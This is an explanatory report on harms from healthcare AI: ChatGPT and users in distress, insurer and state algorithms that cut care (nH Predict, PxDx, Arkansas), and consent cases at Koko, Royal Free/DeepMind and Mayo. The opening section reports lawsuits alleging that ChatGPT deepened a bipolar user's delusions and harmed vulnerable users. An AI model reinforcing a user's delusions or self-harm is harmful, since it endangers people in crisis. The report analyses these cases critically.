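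OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show signs of possible psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, respectively. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT made these people worse, helped them or had no effect, and many would have been in distress without it. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's own method for detecting distress in text.

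It is hard to tell from deaths whether a chatbot raises or lowers its users' risk of suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone, and many of them might have discussed their distress with it. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the number of deaths would change by about 720 a year, which would not be visible in the number of lawsuits or in national statistics.

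Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of mental illness as well as something that worsens it. Someone entering a manic episode, for example, may sleep less and spend more hours with a chatbot. Cause and effect will be hard to separate in cases such as the one in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that seven suits filed in November 2025 involve alleged harm even to people with no earlier mental illness. An existing illness is a less likely explanation for harm to these people, but first episodes of psychosis and depression also occur in people who have never used a chatbot.

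Full conversation records can strengthen or weaken an individual claim by showing whether the delusion or suicidal plan appeared first in the user's messages or in the chatbot's replies. To measure the effect across all users, a company could, with independent ethical review and users' consent, randomly give some of them an added safeguard and compare outcomes in the two groups. Detecting a 10% difference in suicide deaths would require following about 18 million people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI would also need access to death records. A study of more common outcomes, such as symptoms of depression or visits to an emergency department, could be far smaller.

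## Algorithms used to refuse or cut care

Insurers and government agencies use algorithms to help decide how much care to pay for. Unlike a chatbot, such a tool can harm a patient without giving any medical advice. Even if her doctors and nurses judge her needs correctly, she may have to go home because she can't afford to stay once the insurer or agency stops paying.

The best-known example is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary naviHealth owns the tool, uses it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people. It covers about half of those eligible. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money when it pays for less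 care.

### How a forecast becomes a refusal

Patients suing UnitedHealth say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million past patients, then estimates the patient's length of stay and discharge date.

In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman who lives alone enters a nursing home to recover from a broken hip. Of 100 similar patients in a forecasting tool's database, half left within 17 days and a quarter stayed longer than 24, so the tool forecasts a stay of 17 days. That forecast is useful for planning help at home, but if the insurer treats it as a limit, patients who need more than 24 days lose at least a week of care. The forecast is also based on how long earlier patients stayed, which may be shorter than they needed because some may have left when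 their insurer stopped paying.

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide. This legal test depends on the individual patient, so it can't be decided from the average stay of similar patients.

UnitedHealth says nH Predict's forecast helps staff and families plan. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. They use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator either extends coverage or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who can end coverage.

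Even on this account, the forecast can affect a patient whose physician never looks at it. A short forecast can lead to an earlier first review, which leaves time for more reviews. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient's risk would be 5% with one review and about 14% with three.

### Targets and one-second reviews

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, citing a 2023 report on internal documents by the health news site STAT. They also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections. UnitedHealth Group denied both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

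One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator would have almost no room to use her own judgment. If it applied to the average of her caseload, she could let one patient stay five days longer only by cutting a total of five days from other patients' stays. Either way, she might follow a forecast she knew was wrong. This is a different problem from automation bias, and training wouldn't fix it.

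Very short reviews can also make human approval meaningless. In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check claims for treatment that patients had already received. The system checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover that test or procedure. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse many such claims at once without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

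At 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. In that time a doctor can confirm that a claim is on a list, but can't read why another doctor ordered the test.

Cigna replied that PxDx "does not use AI" and is a simple sorting technology for low-cost tests and procedures, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about AI lawsuits. That is plausible. Patients had also already been treated, so the usual harm was an unexpected bill rather than missed care. But neither point explains how a doctor could judge medical necessity in about a second. The site also reports that a federal judge allowed a class action over PxDx to proceed in March 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish them.

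### The Lokken case

The suit against UnitedHealth is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing home care from July 1 to July 20, then stopped because it considered further care medically unnecessary. He had started physical therapy only about two and a half weeks earlier. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died in July 2023.

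Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, lost her coverage about two weeks after she entered a nursing facility. According to the complaint, she couldn't walk unaided, eat solid food or speak more than a few words. She went home on January 3, 2024, fell three days later, and was in hospital with a brain bleed three days after that. If this account is accurate, ending her care early may well have injured her, but the account doesn't show whether nH Predict influenced the decision to end her coverage. Clemens and two other plaintiffs have died since their lawyers filed the amended complaint in April 2024.

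In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case, including claims of negligence and unfair insurance practices, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides those claims (Hilton, 2025, *Minnesota judge*). He let two related claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise by using AI.

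The remaining question in the case against UnitedHealth is who made the decisions to refuse care. The plaintiffs could win without proving that any refusal was medically wrong, but proving that many were would not be enough on its own.

UnitedHealth says that only physicians refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says its medical directors have never relied on the tool to refuse care in advance, and that coordinators stopped using it for advance requests in May 2023. The company supported these statements with declarations from its own staff, which carry more weight than a press statement but come from one side. Both sides could be partly right, since a physician may sign every refusal while the forecast and staff targets influence which cases reach that physician, and when.

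Internal records could show how much the forecast mattered. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over many of them, some dating back to January 2017:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions | The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
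| Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth | The company's general revenue and profit figures |
| Performance, pay and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Records of government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | Records of its internal investigations |
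| The membership of its AI review board and the board's records on nH Predict | |

UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in refusing coverage to 300 potential class members, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how staff used the forecasts, but they will struggle to test the forecasts' accuracy without the data and source code. The law firm doesn't expect the documents to become public.

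The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case now seek damages partly on the theory that members overpaid for a service they didn't get. On September 1, 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence to this claim, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices filed with a regulator. By September the court had not certified a class, so the case did not yet formally cover anyone beyond the named plaintiffs. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) required the plaintiffs to request class certification by December 31, 2026, and the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. At the September hearing, the court postponed one earlier deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest, so a trial may come later.

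### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure first appeared in the plaintiffs' original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which alleged "upon information and belief" that over 90% of refusals "are reversed" through internal appeals or hearings before a federal judge. Lawyers use "upon information and belief" for something they believe but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the figure, and neither version of the complaint cites a source for it.

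Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it can only cover refusals that someone appealed, and the plaintiffs say patients appeal about 0.2% of refusals. It also isn't an error rate for nH Predict. The tool forecasts a number of days, so its error would be the gap between the forecast and the time a patient needed.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests. Ten patients appeal and nine win. Nine refusals were wrong and one was right, if the appeals were decided correctly, but nobody has checked the other 990. If all 990 were right, 9 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, or 0.9%. If all 990 were wrong, the total is 999, or 99.9%. In general, if a is the share of refusals appealed and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of wrong refusals lies between

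a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The range narrows only when more people appeal. The 0.2% figure comes from a study of plans bought under the Affordable Care Act, and Medicare Advantage members appeal much more often. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. With these figures, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%.

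Appealed refusals are also unlikely to be typical, because people with a strong case, or with relatives who can help, are probably more likely to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a reasonable refusal because the doctor has sent a missing document. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually gives up or pays when an appeal reaches a judge, to avoid further review. If so, some refusals were reversed for tactical reasons and not because anyone found that the patient needed care.

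A failed appeal doesn't prove a refusal was right. Clemens lost her appeal days before she went home and fell. Glennette Kell, whose leg was immobilized by pins, won her first appeal but lost her second two weeks later, when she still couldn't walk.

### A sample that would measure wrong refusals

To measure the share of wrong refusals, researchers would need a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. Independent clinicians would judge each patient's records against Medicare's rules, without seeing the forecast or the insurer's decision. Mixing in approved cases would keep them from assuming that every file was a refusal. The number of refusals needed for a margin of error d, at 95% confidence, is at most

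n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires a sample of 385 refusals. The 300 cases in the court's order would give a margin of about 6 points if they were chosen at random and reviewers had the medical records.

In 2022 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a smaller study of this kind, which reviewed 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

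That rate is far below 90%, but if it applied to all 3.2 million refusals in 2023, about 416,000 of them would have been wrong. The study covered many kinds of care and several insurers, and UnitedHealth didn't begin using nH Predict until the following month. The study is therefore better evidence about Medicare Advantage in general than about this tool.

### What the Senate inquiry found

The strongest official evidence about UnitedHealth shows how often it refused care, but not how often those refusals were wrong. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Together, these companies cover about 60% of Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of advance requests for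 post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

This rise began after naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019, but that doesn't prove nH Predict caused it. UnitedHealth changed the staff and procedures as well as the software. The pandemic also disrupted hospital discharges and insurers' rules in 2020, so that year is a poor baseline. LeadingAge's members report large increases in requests for approval, and a refusal rate can rise if more of the requests are borderline. The figures also count requests made before care began, whereas Lokken and Clemens lost coverage during their stays. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterized its practices.

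The documents also show that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct bad refusals before they reach patients, or to find patients who are unlikely to appeal. The report doesn't establish that the company used one for either purpose.

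### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Governments have also used algorithms to cut care. Arkansas runs a Medicaid program that pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to set each person's weekly hours of care. The state then introduced software that used answers from an assessment interview to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

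Algorithms have cut care for many people. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. A cut of this size can leave someone unable to use the toilet or get out of bed for much of the day.

The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that came to light during the litigation. It affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours of care. The software also failed to account properly for diabetes. In another case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. The software used fixed rules and did not learn from data, so anyone with those rules and a set of realistic cases could have looked for these errors before launch.

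In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system. It found that the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new rule before it took effect, as the law required. A lower court made the ban permanent in May 2018. As in the Lokken case, the courts ruled on the process, not on how many hours Dobbs or anyone else needed. Without the litigation, the coding error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

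### Rules on automated coverage decisions

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that under these rules an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify.

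This guidance forbids the practice that the Lokken plaintiffs allege, but it is hard to enforce from outside because a refusal letter looks the same whether the physician studied the patient's records for twenty minutes or approved a date suggested by software.

Since January 2026, insurers in Medicare Advantage and some other public programs must also decide requests within seven days, or 72 hours for urgent ones, and give a specific reason for any refusal. They must publish their refusal rates and the share of refusals reversed on appeal. These figures combine all services, so routine approvals can hide a high refusal rate for nursing homes. The Senate report had recommended that CMS collect figures by type of service, investigate sharp rises in refusals and limit the influence of predictive technology on human reviewers, according to AJMC.

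Some states have gone further. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and bars AI tools from basing their output only on data about groups of patients. But federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so these laws offer little protection to patients like Lokken.

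European Union law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, with some exceptions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an insurer that rarely departs from an algorithm's forecast might not be exempt just because a person signs its decisions.

### Checks that would have exposed these faults

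UnitedHealth could check its own records to see whether staff treat the forecast as a limit. If they do, many more stays will end on the forecast date or just before it than just after. If they use the forecast only for planning, coverage end dates should be spread widely around it. The company could also compare refusals of advance requests before and after May 2023, when it says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for those requests. A sudden fall then, without a similar fall at insurers that made no such change, would suggest that the tool had been increasing refusals.

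naviHealth could get a firmer answer by showing the forecast to a randomly chosen half of its coordinators and hiding it from the rest. Any lasting difference between the two groups in refusals, falls or returns to hospital would then be due to the forecast. Because this experiment would affect patients' care, it would need independent ethical review.

Insurers should also test the people who sign refusals. A supervisor could add clearly valid claims to a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer approves. Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each claim would refuse nearly all of these valid claims. An easier way to spot careless review would be to track how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, since a reviewer who never disagrees in thousands of cases is probably not reviewing them.

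Arkansas should have tested the software in a silent trial. For a few months, it could have run the software alongside the nurses' assessments and sent a second nurse to visit each person whose hours would have fallen sharply. Comparing the results by diagnosis would probably have revealed the mistake with cerebral palsy. Publishing the rules in advance, as the law required, would also have given disabled people and their lawyers a chance to find it.

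## Experiments on patients and use of their records without consent

More testing would have exposed many of the faults described so far, but testing requires patients or their records. An organization that uses either without permission can wrong people even if the tool works and nobody is injured. This became a public issue after an emotional support service sent about 4,000 people messages written partly by AI, and a London hospital gave a technology company the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app.

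Patients usually accept treatment because a doctor is trying to help them. Research is meant to produce knowledge and may not help the people studied. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2023), US law therefore gives people in federally regulated research stronger rights to informed consent than it gives patients receiving treatment.

### How an institutional review board works

The Common Rule is the main set of US rules for research on people. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as "a systematic investigation" designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people or hospital studied. It counts as research on people if the investigators obtain information by interacting with living individuals, or if they use private information that identifies them. A study that uses only medical records can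 therefore count as research on people.

An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project can't help review it. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and can suspend it later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can block a study the board approved, but they can't approve one it hasn't.

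Before it approves a study, the board must find that the researchers have kept the risks low, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge. It also considers whether the researchers choose participants fairly, how they will protect privacy, and whether children or other vulnerable people need extra protection. But boards are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying a study's results. A board could approve a project to predict patients' costs without asking whether hospitals would later use the predictions to decide who gets extra care.

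Researchers normally need each person's consent before they start. They must explain that the project is research, what will happen, which procedures are experimental and what the foreseeable risks and benefits are. They must also describe any alternatives and say that people can refuse, or leave at any time, without penalty. The most important facts must come first, and researchers can't use the consent form to ask anyone to give up legal rights.

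A review board can waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare, and the study could not practicably go ahead without it. Minimal risk means no more than people face in daily life or in a routine examination. Many silent trials would probably qualify, because their main risk is a leak of records and a hospital could not practicably ask 100,000 emergency patients for permission.

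Other studies are exempt, which means that most of the Common Rule doesn't apply to them. These are the categories most relevant to medical AI:

| Exempt category | Main conditions | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | Researchers don't record identities, or disclosure of the answers couldn't harm anyone, or a board checks the privacy protections | Asking nurses whether a sepsis alert is useful |
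| Harmless behavioural experiments | Participants are adults who agree beforehand; the experiment is brief and painless; any deception has their advance permission | Paying adults to judge made-up symptoms with and without a chatbot |
| Existing records or samples | They are public, or researchers record nothing that identifies anyone, or federal health privacy rules already govern the use | Training a model on X-rays after removing names |
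| Records covered by broad consent | Patients agreed earlier to future research of this general kind, and a board confirms that the study fits | Reusing scans that patients donated for cancer research |

The Common Rule exempts many federally backed studies of changes to public benefits. A federal trial of an algorithm like the one that cut home care in Arkansas might therefore not need approval from an ethics board.

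### Projects that fall outside the rules

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency runs, funds or otherwise regulates, so a company that pays for its own study may be outside it. The FDA has separate rules, which according to Marshall University cover any experiment that involves people and a "test article", such as a medical device. Under those rules, a company testing cancer-detection software on patients would normally need review by an ethics board, but one testing a new way of comforting people online may not if its software doesn't count as a medical device.

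Hospitals can also avoid review by calling a project quality improvement. The University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* quotes federal guidance that the research rules don't apply to a project if its only purposes are to introduce a practice that improves care and to collect data on it for clinical, practical or administrative use. HHS gives the example of a group of hospitals that adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then checks whether errors fall.

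A project labelled quality improvement may also be research if a hospital introduces an untested treatment or tool partly to gather scientific evidence of whether it works. For example, a hospital that installs a new AI alert and counts the alarms to plan staffing is probably doing quality improvement. If it installs the alert on half its wards and compares deaths to find out whether such alerts save lives, it is probably doing research, even though the alert and its risks to a patient are the same.

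### AI-written messages at Koko

Koko is a nonprofit that connects teenagers and adults who need emotional support with volunteers on messaging apps, as Benj Edwards reported for Ars Technica. Its users expect to exchange messages with an anonymous volunteer, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). In October 2022, Koko let the people writing replies request a draft from a bot built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They could edit, send or reject the draft. Over a few days, about 4,000 people received help this way, in some 30,000 messages.

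Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the results on Twitter in January 2023. People had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and response times had halved. But, he wrote, "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people who came to it for help.

Morris said they had misunderstood him. He told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that the "people" in that sentence were himself and his team, and that they ended the test because the messages felt "kind of sterile". He said that Koko had explained the bot when users signed up, and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". According to Advisory Board (2023), he also said that users had to opt in.

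Even if all of that is accurate, the people receiving the messages may not have consented. *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (New Scientist, 2023) reports that the users writing replies could choose whether to use the bot. The person in distress would have seen the note only when the message arrived, and it is unclear whether they could have asked for replies from humans alone. Anyone who had joined Koko months earlier may also have missed an explanation given at sign-up.

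### Was the Koko test exempt?

According to Kowatek's *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Morris said the test was exempt from the consent rules. His reasons were that everyone has to consent to use Koko, that the organization's earlier published research had also been exempt, and that he had no plans to publish the results.

These reasons are weak. Agreeing to a service's terms is not the same as agreeing to an experiment after hearing its purpose and risks. An exemption depends on what a particular study does, so one for Koko's earlier studies can't cover a new study that showed AI-written text to people in distress. Under HHS guidance, a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it.

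The closest exemption is the one for harmless behavioural experiments. It covers only adults, and New Scientist reported that more than 2 million people had used Koko, most of them adolescents. Participants must also agree in advance, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find the experiment offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are online games and puzzles. Having a human check each draft made Koko's test safer, but it is still hard to call untested messages harmless when they go to people who may be suicidal.

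Morris could argue more plausibly that the test wasn't research, because Koko was trying out a product feature. Cass could have said the same about the upgrade that let Tessa write new answers. But Koko compared the ratings and speed of AI-assisted and human messages, and its founder told the public what it had learned. A university team planning the same comparison would probably have had to submit it to an ethics board.

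Koko probably didn't break the research rules, but only because they didn't apply to the company, not because the test qualified for an exemption. Gizmodo reported that the experiment neither needed nor received IRB approval, since private companies offering mental health support outside a formal medical setting are in a legal grey area. Users faced the same risks as they would have in a university study, without any of its protections.

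Public accounts of the test don't describe anyone being injured. The high ratings suggest that many people liked the messages, but they don't measure whether anyone felt worse after learning where the messages came from. They also don't resolve the ethical objection. According to Advisory Board, Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it "grossly unethical" to use AI without informing users, partly because no professional body had checked whether the AI worked or what its risks were. If Morris's account is right, Koko informed people, but perhaps too late for them to refuse.

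### The Royal Free and DeepMind

On September 30, 2015, the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust that runs a London hospital, signed an agreement giving DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, access to about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. The trust and DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is easy to miss early. Streams applied a fixed formula to blood test results and did not use machine learning, but an AI tool would have raised the same questions about the records.

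In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, ruled against the hospital trust, but not DeepMind, for failing to comply with that law. According to ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test, and they would not reasonably have expected it to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports that the trust broke at least four of the law's eight data protection principles.

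The ICO based its ruling largely on the fact that Streams was still undergoing tests after the trust had transferred the data, according to a news digest from NHFT Libraries (2017). A hypothetical patient who broke his wrist in 2012 would expect the doctors treating him to read his records. He would have no reason to expect the hospital to send them to a technology company three years later to test kidney software.

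### Useful software and unlawful data use

An app can help patients even if the hospital that tested it broke the law. Researchers could judge whether Streams was useful by measuring whether people with kidney injury got treatment sooner. The ICO judged whether the data use was lawful by examining the trust's legal basis for sharing the records and what it had told patients. Evidence that the app later saved lives would not show that the trust had told patients about the data use in 2015.

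The ICO let Streams continue to use the data, but asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the trust had done all three and now complied with data protection law. The ICO also accepted that the trust had needed large volumes of data during clinical testing to keep patients safe.

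The ICO still disputed how the audit had applied the common-law duty of confidence that British doctors also owe patients. The audit had judged compliance by the clinician's conscience and not by what patients would expect, which the ICO thought did not match accepted thinking. The matter was outside the ICO's powers, so it could only call for clearer guidance.

The ICO did not fine the trust. It could have done so only if the breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. The ruling therefore didn't depend on anyone being hurt. The patients lost the chance to object before a company received their health information, which for some could have included conditions they had told nobody else about.

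Loss of trust can lead to physical harm later, for instance if a patient hides a drug problem from her next doctor because she fears who will see the information. The ICO didn't find that this had happened. Consent also doesn't make a tool safer. If Streams had missed a case of kidney injury, the patient would have been just as ill even if she had consented to the use of her records.

### The lawsuit against Mayo Clinic

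Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group based in Minnesota, had a review board. Traci Tamiko Eto became its director of research operations in December 2023, and her job included building safeguards for Mayo's AI work. On July 6, 2026, she sued Mayo in federal court, alleging that it had retaliated against her for raising privacy and safety concerns and then dismissed her.

Some of Eto's most serious allegations concern MAYA, a digital assistant for Mayo's staff. Mayo Clinic lists a study of how well the assistant helped employees retrieve data. According to Digital Health Insights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026), Eto reported in November 2024 that the study team had exaggerated what MAYA could do and deleted unfavourable results. She also said the team had used unapproved medical software in live clinical work. According to her complaint,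 ten other whistleblower reports alleged that people on the study had tried to hide a 67% error rate.

Eto alleges that two executives approved the study anyway and exempted it from the board's review. One was the board's senior chair. When Eto asked for an explanation, the other allegedly told her that fixing the problem would take "political capital" he wasn't willing to use.

The 67% figure is hard to interpret without the study's records. In two thirds of cases, MAYA might have given staff the wrong patient's test result, which would be dangerous, or it might have left one document out of a long list. Deleting results could hide either problem. Suppose an assistant answers 200 of a team's 300 questions wrong, an error rate of 67%. If the team deletes 180 of the wrong answers, only 20 of the remaining 120 are wrong, and the error rate appears to be 17%. If the original logs survive, an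 investigator could use them to check whether results were deleted in this way.

An exemption for the MAYA study could have been legitimate, because the participants were employees and testing a search tool might count as quality improvement. But if the team used unapproved medical software on live cases, the FDA's rules for experiments with devices may have applied, and those rules don't depend on whether the participants were staff.

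She also says a federally funded project would have put patients' genome data into a widely accessible database, although their consent forms didn't cover such sharing. She says an executive told her to approve the sale of patients' tissue or other samples without IRB review. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI*, she also alleges that a colleague authorized heart surgery with a high-risk experimental device that the IRB had not reviewed.

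Mayo told MPR News that it "categorically denies" the allegations (*‘If you’re not first, you’re last’*, 2026). It had earlier said that its research follows the law and that it builds privacy, security and compliance into its AI work. In late July it filed a 33-page memorandum disputing Eto's claims, especially the claim that her dismissal was discriminatory. Mayo has asked the court to dismiss the case, and that request was under review as of the latest report, Paubox's *Mayo Clinic sued over AI privacy concerns*. Eto's allegations remain untested, and they describe risks to patients rather than a known injury from MAYA.

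The court may never decide whether MAYA was unsafe, because Eto is suing over how Mayo treated her. One of her claims is under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, which is relevant because Mayo must certify that it follows the research rules when it takes federal grants. In 2016, in an earlier case against Mayo, the federal appeals court covering Minnesota held that a whistleblower suing under this law must prove that the employer retaliated solely because of the whistleblowing, according to Ropes & Gray's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Retaliation Under FCA Requires Showing That Retaliation Was* (2016).

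Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* reported that Mayo told Eto it was cutting her position as part of a restructuring, while she alleges that nobody else lost a job in it. If the court finds that Mayo had another reason to dismiss her, she could lose her retaliation claim even if everything she reported about MAYA was true.

### Delay, and untested tools that nobody reviews

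Eto says that when she asked for another review of how Mayo removed identities from patient data, her supervisor didn't dispute her concerns but said the review would slow research and Mayo would lose its competitive advantage. Commercial advantage is a poor reason to skip a review, but delay can also hurt patients. David Singletary, who co-founded the health data company SubSalt, told MPR News that "the cost of inaction today is enormous", and that inaction worries him more than hospitals taking unethical shortcuts.

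A three-month review leads to six more deaths if the tool would have prevented two a month, and six fewer if it would have caused two a month. It prevents more deaths in the second case if the board then rejects the tool. Hospitals usually can't know which case they are in before they test the tool, so the argument that review delays cause deaths is most convincing for tools already supported by good evidence.

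Francis Shen, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told MPR News that ethics review is not as slow as many people think. One experienced review board member can approve many minimal-risk studies without a meeting, though only the full board can reject one. When a federally funded study takes place at several US hospitals, one board generally reviews it for all of them.

The rules are harder to defend when they make it harder for a hospital to test a tool than to simply start using it. Suppose two hospitals, each with 10,000 patients, buy the same untested program, and neither knows that it raises the rate of serious complications from 1% to 1.5%. Hospital A uses it for everyone as a routine improvement. It has 150 complications instead of 100, and may never notice the increase because it has nothing to compare them with. Hospital B uses the program for a randomly chosen half of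 its patients and finds 75 complications in that half and 50 in the other. It has harmed 25 people instead of 50, and it has good reason to stop.

Yet because Hospital B is doing research, it may need a board's approval and its patients' consent, while Hospital A may need neither. Lighter rules for studies like B's would reduce the incentive to skip testing, but they would not protect the patients at A. Those patients would be better protected if someone independent reviewed every untested tool before use, whether or not the hospital called the project research. That would add to the work of boards that researchers already find slow, and some hospitals have assigned these reviews to separate AI committees instead.

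## Which reviews could have stopped these failures

A hospital that installs an AI tool as a routine improvement can often avoid IRB review, and many of the tools described so far either needed no FDA clearance or could get it without a trial on patients. Other reviews can fill some of the gap, though US law requires few of them. A hospital AI committee can examine a tool before the hospital buys it, and a silent trial can test it before anyone acts on its output. In England, National Health Service (NHS) organizations must also prepare a clinical safety case. After launch, someone can review each software change and collect incident reports.

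### Software outside device review

The FDA can keep software off the market only if the software meets the definition of a medical device, and much healthcare AI does not, as Bettelheim noted in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, exempts software for administration, record keeping and general wellness. It also exempts software that meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace; it works from medical information, such as a patient's chart or a treatment guideline; it advises health professionals rather than patients; and it lets them see the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

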